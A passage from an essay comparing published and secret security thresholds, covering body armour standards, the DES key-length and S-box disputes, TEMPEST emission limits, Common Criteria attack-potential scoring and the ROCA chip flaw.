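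The NIJ suspended the certification of every model containing Zylon at once. In Body Armor News' *Armor Holdings, Inc. Reaffirms Confidence in Safety of Its Body Armor Products*, one manufacturer insisted that its own tests showed its vests were safe. The government made $33.6 million available to help replace Zylon vests, according to American City & County's *DOJ Allots $33.6 Million To Replace Zylon Vests*.

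Criminals could learn from the announcement that many officers were wearing vests that might not work. The NIJ made it anyway, and advised officers to keep wearing the vests until they could replace them. This disclosed far more than the name of one bullet, and it went against Giuliani's argument in 1982 that publicising a weakness would endanger officers. But the information was more useful to police than to criminals, because a department could read a vest's label and order a new one, while a criminal could not see which fibre was inside.

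These events are better evidence that publication brings accountability than that it brings outside correction. No outside reader of the standard pointed out that it ignored ageing until an officer had been shot, and the Justice Department's own researchers then established how widespread the problem was. The trade magazine American Cop attributes much of the 2008 revision of the standard to the Zylon failures. Laboratories now tumble some soft panels in a machine and soak others in water before shooting at them. Since 2023 they have fired at these worn panels at the full listed speed, instead of the lower speed the 2008 version allowed.

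The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) also publishes a list of the models that have passed its tests. About 37 percent of the models that manufacturers submit fail and never appear on it. Testing is voluntary, according to *NIJ Ballistic-Resistant Body Armor Standards Updates* (2023), so a company can sell an untested vest. Police departments can use the list to refuse vests that have not passed.

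### Plates for soldiers

The Army and the NIJ have worked together on test methods since 2013. They use common procedures, developed through ASTM, for preparing the clay, measuring dents and recording shots. The NIJ also copied an Army test in which the laboratory fires at the highest point of a curved plate, where the plate may be weaker. But Greene and colleagues note that police and military users each keep control of which threats their own armour must stop.

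The police and Army lists overlap. All but one of the rifle bullets in the police standard are American military types, and the highest police level uses an armour-piercing military round. Hiding those would achieve little, since armies around the world know them well. The Army restricts the bullets whose inclusion on its list would tell an enemy something new.

The reasons for secrecy are stronger for soldiers' armour than for police armour. If an enemy army knew exactly what American plates could stop, it could issue its whole force a round just good enough to pierce them, and it would have years and laboratories to develop one. The list of test bullets could also reveal which foreign bullets American intelligence has obtained and studied. Few of the people who shoot at police officers could use such information.

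The reasons for publication are also weaker for military plates. The police standard serves thousands of departments that cannot test vests themselves, whereas the Army buys plates in bulk and can test them before accepting them. It has to share the restricted bullets only with its laboratories and the companies competing for its contracts. Soldiers cannot choose their own plates, so a public rating would not help them.

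It might help soldiers to know whether the Army tested their plates properly, but they depend on auditors to find out. In 2009 the Defense Department's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) each criticised the Army's testing. GAO found that the Army had departed from its own procedures in ways that let some designs pass when they should have failed. After the inspector general's report, the Army recalled about 16,000 sets of plates but maintained that they were safe.

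These auditors did for military plates some of what police departments and laboratories can do for vests, and the public learned of the faults without learning what the restricted bullets were. The auditors checked whether the Army had followed its test procedure, which an outsider could also have done if the Army had released the test records. But only people with access to the full list of bullets can judge whether the Army is testing against the right ones.

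## The Data Encryption Standard and the TEMPEST limits: one threshold published, one classified

The US Army keeps some of its test bullets secret partly because the list could reveal what American intelligence has obtained. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar problem with much of what it writes, because it both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. If it publishes the attacks that a defence must resist, it may reveal attacks that it uses.

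The NSA helped shape two protections with very different thresholds. The government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect its unclassified computer data, and anyone can work out the standard's threshold from the published text. TEMPEST is the government's name for the problem of equipment leaking information through stray signals, and the government classifies its limits on those signals.

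### Seventy-two quadrillion keys

DES encrypts a message in 64-bit blocks with a secret 56-bit key. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who has an encrypted block and its original text can try one key after another until he finds the one that turns the text into the block, a method called exhaustive search. Anyone who can try all 2⁵⁶ keys while the message still matters is certain to find the right one, so the threshold is just under 2⁵⁶ trials in that time.

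The arithmetic is simple:

time to try every key = 2⁵⁶ ÷ keys tried per second

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, ran a machine that tried 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes about nine and a half days, and finding the right one takes half that on average. EFF (1999) reported that it and a worldwide team had reached 240 billion keys a second the following January, which cuts the full search to three and a half days and the average to 42 hours.

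An attacker who can try only a quarter of the keys will succeed one time in four, so the cipher's protection declines gradually, as the NRC expects of a guard force.

The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which issued DES, wanted the threshold to be public. Its requirements appear in *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977). A candidate cipher had to offer a known level of protection, normally expressed as the time or number of operations needed to recover the key, and that protection had to depend only on the secrecy of the key, as Kerckhoffs had advised. The bureau could not have hidden the key length anyway, because every company that built a DES device had to know it.

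At that workshop, in September 1976, NBS official Seymour Jeffery said he thought a 56-bit key was adequate against any threat below $50 million and perhaps not adequate above it.

### The machine that Diffie and Hellman costed

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, thought that a wealthy attacker could already afford the search. They argued this at an NBS workshop in August 1976 and in the magazine *Computer* in June 1977.

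Their proposed machine had a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond. At a trillion keys a second, it would try every DES key in 20 hours and find the right one in 10 on average. Meissner (1976), in *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*, gives their price as $20 million, or about $5,000 per key when spread over the machine's working life. That implies about 4,000 keys, or four and a half years of continuous running. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years.

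The chips would work independently, so the machine could keep running when some of them failed. Diffie worried less about a criminal building it in secret than about the NSA, which had the means to build it. He and Hellman wanted keys of 128 to 256 bits, and Diffie pointed out that only about a fifth of the cipher's circuitry depended on the key.

NBS had invited chip and computer engineers to examine the idea, and they criticized it in detail. Some argued that a $10 chip would need 40 microseconds per key instead of one. Special chips would probably cost $50 to $100 apiece in an order of a million. The workshop's own version of the machine would have cost $72 million, drawn 12 megawatts with its cooling, and not been ready before 1990. Even then, its designers gave it only a 10 to 20 percent chance of success. Walter Tuchman, spokesman for the IBM team that designed DES, thought the machine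 would cost about ten times the Stanford estimate. Manufacturers also objected to a longer key. Motorola expected a chip only 10 percent more complex to take about two years longer to produce, and Collins Radio said it could not make its high-speed chip at all with a longer key.

Participants in the September workshop mostly accepted 56 bits for business use, though they thought 64 would have been better and 48 too few. They noted that anyone who wanted more protection could encrypt a message twice. In comments that NBS published the next year, the NSA also called the key length adequate.

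Both sides of the DES dispute argued about the price and speed of chips, and outsiders could check every step, whereas people who commented on the NRC's design basis threat (DBT) could only guess at the number they were criticising. Checking the steps did not settle the DES dispute, because the answer depended on how fast electronics would improve.

In 1978 the staff of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reviewed the dispute with access to classified material. The committee's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) reported that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. The committee declined to judge how long a search for the key would take, but reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists it consulted thought DES more than adequate for at least five to ten years.

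### What the search cost in the end

Other cryptographers kept revising the estimate. Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, described a complete design for a $1 million machine, using mature technology so that the design could not be dismissed as speculation about future technology. EFF then built a DES-cracking machine to disprove government claims that cracking a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers several months.

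| Machine | Cost | Average time to find a key | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours | Proposal |
| NBS workshop, 1976 | $72 million | About 10 hours | Forecast for 1990 |
| Wiener, 1994 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | Detailed design |
| EFF, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 4.7 days | Built and tested |

EFF built its machine in less than a year and found the key to a public test message in 56 hours, with some luck, after searching only about a quarter of the keys. According to Rambus, which later bought the principal designer's firm, most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

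The critics were right that the key was too short, but too pessimistic about the date. They had expected a $200,000 machine by the mid-1980s. The first publicly known one, built by EFF, appeared about twelve years later and was slower than they had predicted. The official forecast was less accurate, since EFF's machine cost less than 1 percent of the price the workshop had estimated. EFF called its machine the first *unclassified* hardware of its kind, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA had built one earlier.

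Publication let outsiders identify the weakness in DES before the government adopted the standard, but it did not make anyone fix it. By late 1997 DES was in 466 American products and 281 foreign ones. In *Foreword to Cracking DES*, Diffie (1998) predicted that people would keep using it for years, because no proof of insecurity would outweigh what they had invested in the equipment. In 2001 the government adopted a successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, the range Diffie and Hellman had asked for.

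The delay also did more harm than a delay in strengthening a fence would have. A nuclear plant that hires more guards is safer from that day on, but a new cipher does nothing for messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. Diffie warned that everyone had to regard two decades of DES messages as vulnerable, including any stored in the hope of reading them later. A cipher therefore needs enough margin to withstand the attackers who will exist at the end of a secret's useful life.

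### Why the tables looked suspicious

The NBS published the whole of DES, but not the reasons for its design. The most important part of the cipher is its eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without them every step would be linear, and a cryptanalyst could solve for the key with simple algebra. Mathematicians soon noticed that the entries in the tables were not random.

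Tuchman confirmed this at the September 1976 workshop. He said IBM had chosen the entries to make the cipher stronger, but discovered when it sought export approval that it had unintentionally used classified design principles. The NSA had asked IBM not to disclose those principles or the attacks IBM had tried. Instead, he assured the workshop that IBM had spent 17 person-years on analysis and found no shortcut.

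Many participants were unhappy with this. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar had analysed the tables, feared they might hide a trap door, a deliberate weakness that only its designer could use. He said further analysis made him more uneasy. Hellman argued that the NSA had a vested interest in a weak cipher. Others complained that IBM would have an advantage in making the chips. The workshop's chairman, Julian Bigelow, thought the idea of a trap door foolish but could not prove there wasn't one.

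NBS replied that the government always classified the design criteria for its ciphers, and that people could use the standard without them. Lexar had worked out several criteria from the published tables, and in its 1977 comments the NSA confirmed which ones were right. For example, changing one bit of an S-box's input had to change at least two bits of its output. Readers could thus already infer some of the secret criteria from the tables, but not why they mattered.

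### The attack that the criteria resisted

Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, which listed the criteria and disclosed that the IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Academic researchers worked out the attack only in the late 1980s, and the best-known public account is Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*.

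In the attack, a cryptanalyst gets someone who holds the key to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a way he has chosen. He then follows the difference between the two messages through the cipher. The cipher combines the same key bits with both messages, so the key bits cancel out of the difference before it reaches an S-box. Each S-box turns some input differences into particular output differences more often than would happen by chance. If the cryptanalyst can follow a likely chain of differences through most of the cipher's 16 rounds, he can start to deduce the key.

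The secret criteria made such chains very unlikely. For any input difference, at most 8 of the 32 pairs of inputs could produce the same output difference, so a guess about one S-box is right at most a quarter of the time. Other criteria made differences spread into more S-boxes, so the cryptanalyst had to guess right many times in a row.

The designers gave special attention to the pattern that suited an attacker best. It has a probability of 35/8192 every second round, and the attack needs it to hold for 12 rounds, or six times over:

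(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion

This agrees with Biham and Shamir's estimate that their attack would need about 160 trillion chosen messages, or more than a million gigabytes. That is far fewer than the 2⁵⁶ possible keys, but the target's own machine would have to encrypt all the messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. In practice exhaustive search remained the easier attack.

Coppersmith wrote that publishing the criteria would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and so weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. The secrecy therefore mainly protected the NSA's ability to read other people's messages, since DES would have been equally resistant if everyone had known the criteria. The secret lasted about fifteen years, until researchers outside government found the technique themselves.

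Coppersmith had helped to design the tables and admitted to strong opinions about them. But his explanation was more convincing than earlier assurances because readers could test the criteria against the published tables. The Senate committee had reached a similar conclusion in 1978, reporting that the NSA had not tampered with the design. Its evidence was classified, so people who distrusted the NSA had to rely on the committee's judgment.

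The critics turned out to be right about the key length, which was published, but wrong about the tables, whose design criteria were secret. The secrecy also led them to give bad advice. Neil Sloane of Bell Labs recommended replacing the tables with random ones, which would probably have made DES weaker against an attack he did not know about.

But secrecy also kept outsiders from improving the criteria. One criterion kept each single output bit of an S-box from being close to a linear function of the inputs, but as far as Coppersmith could remember, none did the same for combinations of output bits. Such a criterion would have helped to resist linear cryptanalysis, a different attack developed by Mitsuru Matsui. An outside mathematician who saw the list in 1977 might have suggested adding one, although nobody published the attack that made it useful for another 16 years. Even then, according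 to Coppersmith, the attack was harder to carry out than trying every key.

### When the margin is enormous

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as NBS has been called since 1988, now publishes five security categories for the ciphers it is introducing to resist quantum computers. Breaking a category 1 cipher must be at least as hard as searching for a 128-bit AES key. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit AES keys. Categories 2 and 4 instead use the difficulty of finding two inputs that produce the same output from a standard hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. NIST has no reason to keep these thresholds secret.

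A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, which is 2⁷², or about 4.7 × 10²¹, times as many as the 56-bit key of DES. A machine that could try every DES key in one second, hundreds of thousands of times faster than EFF's, would need 4.7 × 10²¹ seconds to try every 128-bit key. That is about 150 trillion years, more than 10,000 times the age of the universe. A billion such machines would still need 150,000 years.

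Knowing this threshold does not help an attacker exceed it, because nobody can do anywhere near that much computation. AES encrypts each block in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so a defender can square the number of possible keys with only about 40 percent more computation.

The calculation assumes that the attacker has no better method than trying keys. A mathematical shortcut would lower the real threshold without changing the published one, which is a reason to let as many people as possible look for shortcuts. A large quantum computer could in theory find a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps, but it would have to take most of them one after another, which reduces the danger. This is partly why NIST compares new ciphers with AES instead of only counting bits.

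Attackers can also bypass the cipher. Joseph Eachus, a computer engineer at Honeywell, told the September 1976 workshop that an adversary would get the best return from bribery and theft. This is another case of displacement, which longer keys encourage. An attacker who cannot break the cipher can try to get the message before the sender encrypts it, and the equipment sometimes leaks the unencrypted text.

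### Limits on stray signals

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio waves and sends faint electrical disturbances down its power and telephone lines. Some of these signals vary with the data the equipment is handling. According to an internal NSA history, declassified in 2007, engineers at Bell Telephone discovered this during the Second World War, when a machine for encrypting teleprinter messages caused spikes on an instrument in another part of the laboratory. The Army doubted that it mattered. The engineers then recorded signals for about an hour from a building across the street from an Army code room in New York, and recovered about three-quarters of the text.

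The government responded by limiting how strong a signal such equipment may emit at each frequency. These limits are a threshold because they rest on assumptions about how close an eavesdropper can get and how good their receiver is.

Officials have released the general principles of TEMPEST but kept the numerical limits secret. In 2000 the NSA released parts of a 1982 handbook on TEMPEST principles, after a freedom of information request by John Young, who ran the document archive Cryptome. It also released parts of its laboratory test manual, with the limits removed. Public descriptions of NATO's scheme list three levels, for an eavesdropper in the next room, about 20 metres away, or about 100 metres away. The signal strengths for each level are secret. Similarly, the IAEA's model DBT has public headings but empty cells.

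In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch postal and telephone company, reported in *Computers & Security* that he could reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from a distance, using a normal television receiver with inexpensive additions. Specialists outside government had generally assumed that only a well-equipped intelligence service could do this. The secrecy had not stopped an outsider from discovering the weakness, but it had left banks and companies unaware of it for decades.

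### Whether civilians need the numbers

Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge University, has made the most detailed argument against secret limits. A manufacturer without clearance cannot design a product to meet the limits, and a buyer without clearance cannot check whether a computer's shielding is adequate. The public limits on radio emissions do not help, because regulators wrote them to prevent interference with broadcasts, and a signal too weak to interfere can still be strong enough for an eavesdropper to read.

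In 2005 Kuhn proposed public limits for civilian use and explained how he derived them. He assumed an eavesdropper at a stated distance with a stated antenna, then allowed for the signal lost through walls and over distance, for background radio noise, and for what the eavesdropper gains by combining many repetitions of the same picture. The limits keep the signal too weak to pick out from the noise. Anyone who thinks the eavesdropper could get closer, or that city noise is lower than Kuhn assumed, can change that figure and recalculate the limit.

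Open research has also produced cheaper protection. In 1998 Kuhn and his colleague Ross Anderson showed that software could make a screen leak less without metal shielding, for example by smoothing the edges of letters.

The case for secrecy is stronger for the TEMPEST limits than for the length of a cipher key, because the margin is much smaller. Shielding is heavy and expensive, so an agency will not buy vastly more of it than it thinks it needs. An eavesdropper can also improve his position in small steps. In open space, a radio signal's field strength doubles when he halves his distance. If he knew that a building met the 100-metre level, he would know that he had to get closer, and he could gain by exceeding the threshold only slightly.

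The TEMPEST limits might reveal the faintest signal that the NSA believes anyone can exploit, and so hint at what it can exploit itself. Foreign governments could also use the limits and test methods to protect their own equipment from American eavesdropping. The NSA hid the criteria behind DES for essentially the same reasons, which were good ones as long as few others knew the attack those criteria guarded against.

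These arguments do less to justify keeping the limits from everyone indefinitely. Contractors who build the equipment have to know them, and a foreign service that obtained one of the machines could measure what it emits. The basic physics is in textbooks. Even if the military limits should remain secret, the government could publish a separate, less demanding set for civilians. It did this with ciphers in 1977, when it offered DES for unclassified data and kept its own ciphers for classified data, and it does much the same with armour for police officers and soldiers. There is no comparable public standard for stray signals.

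How much the secrecy of the TEMPEST limits matters depends on how many civilians face an eavesdropper who can read a screen through its radio signals. Few publicly documented crimes have used this method, and a thief can usually get the same information more easily, for example by stealing a password. Some victims would never notice, so the small number of known cases is weak evidence that the attack is rare. But it may explain why companies have not pressed harder for public limits, while banks and manufacturers joined the argument over DES from the beginning.

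## The Common Criteria: a public points scale for attackers

Civilian buyers cannot judge a computer's shielding by the TEMPEST limits because they are not allowed to read them. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, also serve buyers who cannot test a product themselves and have to trust a laboratory, but the laboratory rates attackers on a published scale. The scale gives points for the effort an attack takes, and each product's maker claims one of five levels of resistance for it. RAND's later security levels for AI model weights similarly each correspond to a class of attacker.

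### From product to certificate

A company that wants a certificate first writes a security target. This document identifies one version of the product in one configuration, and states what the product protects and against what kind of attacker. The company may also follow a protection profile, a template for a type of product such as a network device. An accredited laboratory then studies the design, tests the product and tries to break it. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than thirty countries have agreed to recognise the results, according to *SoK* (2026), an evaluator's review of how evaluations fail, so a company does not have to start again in each one. By 2024 there were 5,394 certificates, according to *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024).

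The NRC chooses the attacker that an American nuclear plant must withstand. Under the Common Criteria, whoever writes the security target or protection profile chooses the attacker, by picking a level from the part of the standard called AVA_VAN (vulnerability assessment, vulnerability analysis). A company can claim a low level, pass honestly and advertise its certificate. The certificate confirms that the product meets its claim, but buyers have to look up the level to learn whether it covers the attackers that concern them.

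### How evaluators score an attack

CCMB's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the manual that the scheme's maintenance board issues to laboratories, sets out the calculation. An evaluator who finds a way to defeat the product adds up points for five factors:

attack potential = elapsed time + expertise + knowledge of the product + window of opportunity + equipment

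Elapsed time runs from the first search for a weakness to the end of the attack. Expertise means general skill. A proficient attacker knows how products of this type behave, while an expert understands the underlying algorithms and hardware and knows how to devise new attacks.

Knowledge of the product means information about this particular design. It is public if anyone can find it on the internet, restricted if the maker shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, sensitive if only certain teams at the maker have it, and critical if only a few individuals do.

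The window of opportunity measures how much access to the product an attack requires. It is rated easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and uses fewer than ten copies, and difficult if he needs it for at least a month or uses at least a hundred copies. Standard equipment is anything he can download or readily obtain. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and bespoke equipment is custom-made, tightly controlled or very expensive.

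| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
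| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

An attacker may have no window of opportunity, for example if a system changes its key every week and the attack takes two weeks. Evaluators then treat the attack as impossible, whatever its score on the other factors.

The attack that matters is the one with the lowest score that actually works. Its score determines which levels the product can claim.

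| Lowest successful score | Attack potential | AVA_VAN levels still open to the product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | None |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-Basic | 1 and 2 |
| 14 to 19 | Moderate | 1 to 3 |
| 20 to 24 | High | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 1 to 5 |

The threshold is therefore 9 points at levels 1 and 2, 13 at level 3, 19 at level 4 and 24 at level 5. Levels 1 and 2 have the same threshold but differ in how hard the evaluators look for flaws. Up to level 2, evaluators need to know only about flaws they could find in security bulletins and mailing lists. From level 3 they must also search conference papers and university theses, and at levels 4 and 5 they must plan a methodical search through all the design evidence.

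The score leaves out the attacker's motivation. CCMB considers motivation relevant when a company decides whether to seek a certificate and at what level, but thinks it is hard to turn into a probability of attack except at the extremes. A DBT leaves out likelihood for much the same reason.

The points are conventions. CCMB warns that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. It also lets evaluators choose values between two rows, so an attack that needs twenty copies of the product could get anything from 1 to 4 points for its window of opportunity. CCMB also warns that several weaknesses that each score highly may together allow an easier attack.

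In CCMB's worked example, users gain access to a system with a number of at least four digits. There are 5,040 four-digit numbers with no repeated digit, and the system also refuses 14 simple sequences such as 3456, which leaves 5,026. It locks a terminal after too many wrong guesses, so an attacker can make at most 60 an hour and needs 2,513 on average, which takes about 42 hours. A layman with standard equipment and no knowledge of the product can do this within days, and CCMB gives the attack 1 point. CCMB says this falls below Basic, although its table starts Basic at 0. The error doesn't affect the result, because the product fails every level either way, but any reader can find it by comparing the two pages.

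### One attack, three scores

An invented example is an encrypted backup drive that small firms keep in their offices. An expert (6 points) wants the files on one firm's drive. He buys a few drives of the same model and spends three weeks (4) finding a weakness and working out how to use it. He needs specialised laboratory equipment (4), only public information (0), and access to the firm's own drive for an afternoon (1). The total is 15, which is Moderate, so the maker can claim level 3 but not level 4.

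If the attack works only for someone who has the drive's internal design, which the maker shares with only some of its teams, that information counts as sensitive and adds 7 points. This one factor raises the total to 22 and moves the attack into the High band, so the maker can claim level 4 even though the drive is no stronger than before.

But the expert may not need the design documents. He could take apart one of his own drives and work out the design in another month, which would raise elapsed time from 4 points to 7 but leave knowledge at 0.

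| Factor | Design is public | Design is secret and he obtains it | Design is secret and he works it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Highest level the maker can claim | 3 | 4 | 3 |

CCMB notes that attackers can often substitute one factor for another, and evaluators must use the combination with the lower score. The drive therefore scores 18. Secrecy adds 3 points instead of 7, which is not enough for level 4.

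### Whether secrecy earns its points

The scale thus rewards a maker for hiding its design, which looks like the reliance on secrecy that Kerckhoffs warned against. Defenders of the scale can answer that it measures effort, and stealing a well-guarded document takes effort. If an attack cannot work without the document, a score that ignored the effort of stealing it would be too low. The credit also gives makers a reason to guard their designs, and laboratories inspect the sites where they do so.

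An evaluator can easily give too much credit for secret design information, as the European certification authorities acknowledge in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products such as payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. Makers guard all sensitive design information, so it may not be obvious how a given piece of it would help a particular attack. Anyone who claims points for critical information must therefore explain why the attacker could not replace it with time and expertise. The maker of the backup drive in the invented example could not do this.

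Unlike the other factors, a design secret can also lose its value suddenly. If somebody leaks the drive's design, the rating of the attack on every drive of that model drops by up to 7 points the same day, and the maker cannot change the design of the drives it has already sold. The equipment an attacker needs may get cheaper, but usually over years.

Two evaluators may also disagree about how well a maker guards a document, or how long an expert would need without it. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, presented in February 2026, Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro repeat an earlier criticism that the methodology for finding and rating weaknesses is too generic, abstract and subjective. All three work for Italy's national cybersecurity agency, so some insiders share the criticism. The credit for secrecy seems fair where the attacker would have to steal the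 information, but too generous where he could buy a few copies of the product and study them for a month.

### A separate table for smart cards

European evaluators use a different table for smart cards, passport chips and similar devices. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the current text, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), for the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on the Common Criteria. Chip and card makers, laboratories and certification bodies helped write the text.

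Under this method, evaluators score an attack once for finding it and again for repeating it, then add the two scores. Finding covers everything up to a step-by-step script that shows the attack works. Repeating means that a different attacker follows the script on another card. The method assumes the worst case, in which the first attacker shares everything he learned, although rival criminal groups may not do so.

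| Factor | Points for finding | Points for repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time: under an hour, a day, a week, a month, longer | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8 |
| Expertise: layman, proficient, expert, several fields | 0, 2, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge: public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0, 2, 3, 5 |
| Copies of the card: under 10, under 30, under 100, more | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
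| Equipment: none, standard, specialised, bespoke, several kinds of bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test samples: not needed or public, restricted, sensitive, critical | 0, 2, 5, 9 | Not allowed |

A month of work earns 3 points for finding an attack but 6 for repeating it. This weighting suits a product that exists in millions of copies. A bank can tolerate an attack that took a year to invent if breaking each further card takes weeks, but not if it takes an hour. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all the cards share, repeating the attack earns no points.

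Scores up to 15 have no rating. The bands above that are Basic (16 to 20), Enhanced-Basic (21 to 24), Moderate (25 to 30) and High (31 or more). A chip that claims AVA_VAN level 5 must withstand every attack that scores 30 or less. Evaluators also have more detailed guidance than the general manual provides, and they generally class equipment that costs up to €10,000 as standard, up to €200,000 as specialised, and anything more expensive as bespoke.

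The table also has a secrecy level above critical, which ENISA calls "Critical+". It covers designs so large and so dependent on the maker's own software that copying them, even with an employee's help, would probably attract attention. Knowledge at this level gets 9 points for finding an attack, almost a third of the total a level 5 chip needs.

Laboratories can work faster with special test samples, such as chips with some protections turned off or chips whose secret key the evaluator already knows. An attacker would find these samples hard to get, so attacks that need them earn extra points, depending on how tightly the maker controls the samples. But attackers may be able to buy a "sibling product", a similar chip already on sale with fewer protections. The maker must analyse whether they could, and the laboratory lowers the points if a sibling product would work instead.

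The laboratory's time is also limited. Testing a new chip at level 5 should take about three person-months, and testing a product built on a certified chip takes one to three. If an attack would take longer, the evaluators estimate the rest. They then explain their score to the maker, who may challenge it. If the two sides cannot agree, the certification body decides.

### What the laboratories keep to themselves

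The EUCC has two assurance levels, "substantial" and "high". According to Malacario and colleagues, "substantial" covers AVA_VAN levels 1 and 2, and "high" covers levels 3 to 5. A buyer still needs to look up the AVA_VAN level of a product rated "high", because on the general table a level 3 product has to withstand attacks of up to 13 points and a level 5 product attacks of up to 24.

Authorities publish almost everything about the threshold. Anyone can download the scoring tables and the bands, and the schemes also publish security targets and certification reports. The restricted material under the EUCC is of three main kinds:

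- Detailed descriptions of attacks, with examples of how evaluators have scored them. ENISA prints only an outline of each type of attack and refers readers who need more to the certification bodies.
- The evaluation report that a laboratory passes on when another company builds a product on a certified chip. The scheme that issued the chip's certificate controls who receives it, and its purpose is to help the next laboratory.
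- The maker's own design information. Critical+ information normally stays on the maker's premises, where evaluators go to read it, and the maker must consult the certification body before sharing it with any other organisation.

Information keeps its rating when it is shared with authorised laboratories and certification bodies, so a critical design is still rated critical after evaluators have read it. That is reasonable if those bodies keep secrets well, but each of them adds people who could leak the design.

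The scheme therefore publishes the existence of the threat specification, its general terms and its exact numbers, but holds back attack methods. In the smart-card table, finding an attack earns 13 points if it takes an expert over a month with specialised equipment. Anyone who gets the expert's script can skip that work, so if the authorities published a catalogue of complete scripts, every vulnerable card would lose such points at once. Publishing the threshold has no such effect, because an attacker who knows that a card withstands 30 points still has to find an attack that works.

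Because the laboratories' catalogue is restricted, outside researchers cannot check whether it includes a particular attack, or whether a laboratory looked for that attack on a particular chip. Customers have to trust the certification body on both points.

### ROCA: a flaw in the keys

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in Czechia, the security company Enigma Bridge and Ca' Foscari University of Venice found a flaw in chips from the German company Infineon. They reported it to Infineon on 1 February, according to the security company Qualys, and published the method later that year under the name ROCA. The chips generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. The keys had a recognisable structure, which let someone with only the public half of a key work out the private half much faster than should have been possible.

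Infineon's customers had used the affected code in identity cards, security tokens and the chips that check a computer when it starts. Certified devices had carried the flaw since at least 2012, according to *ROCA*, a page by Masaryk's CRoCS group. Some were certified at Evaluation Assurance Level 5 or above on the Common Criteria's seven-step scale of how thoroughly a laboratory examines a product.

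The researchers estimated that breaking an RSA key of the common 2,048-bit length would take one processor about 50 years. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* noted that 600 processors could do it in a month. An attacker who already has the method and uses that many computers might score 4 points for time, 3 for proficiency and 4 for specialised equipment on the general table. He needs no access to the chip and no secret information, so the total is 11 points. That is Enhanced-Basic, so a product with this weakness could claim no more than level 2. SecurityWeek's *Experts Find Faster Way to Exploit Infineon Chip Crypto Flaw* reported that other experts soon demonstrated a quicker way to use the flaw, which further lowered the estimate of effort.

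The rules may not have let a laboratory use this score. Under CCMB's 2022 manual, evaluators do not consider attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm when they rate vulnerabilities. Elsewhere in the evaluation, they check only that the product carries out the algorithm correctly. RSA itself was sound, but Infineon's way of choosing keys for it was not, and evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether the exclusion covers that flaw. Like the NRC's omission of attacks by aircraft, the exclusion is published, so anyone could object to it.

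Users bore most of the visible consequences. Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and other companies released updates. Estonia, whose citizens use identity cards to sign documents and vote online, blocked the affected cards on 3 November 2017 and issued new digital certificates for them, according to anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017). State officials said they had found no evidence of identity theft.

It is much harder to establish what happened to the Common Criteria certificates of the chips, and of the products built on them, than to the electronic certificates on the cards. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a project that matches public records of flaws to certified products, this is because certification documents have little common structure and it is often unclear which certified product depends on which. An owner of a certified token may therefore have no easy way to learn that its certificate rests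 on a faulty chip.

### EUCLEAK: a signal that evaluators had to look for

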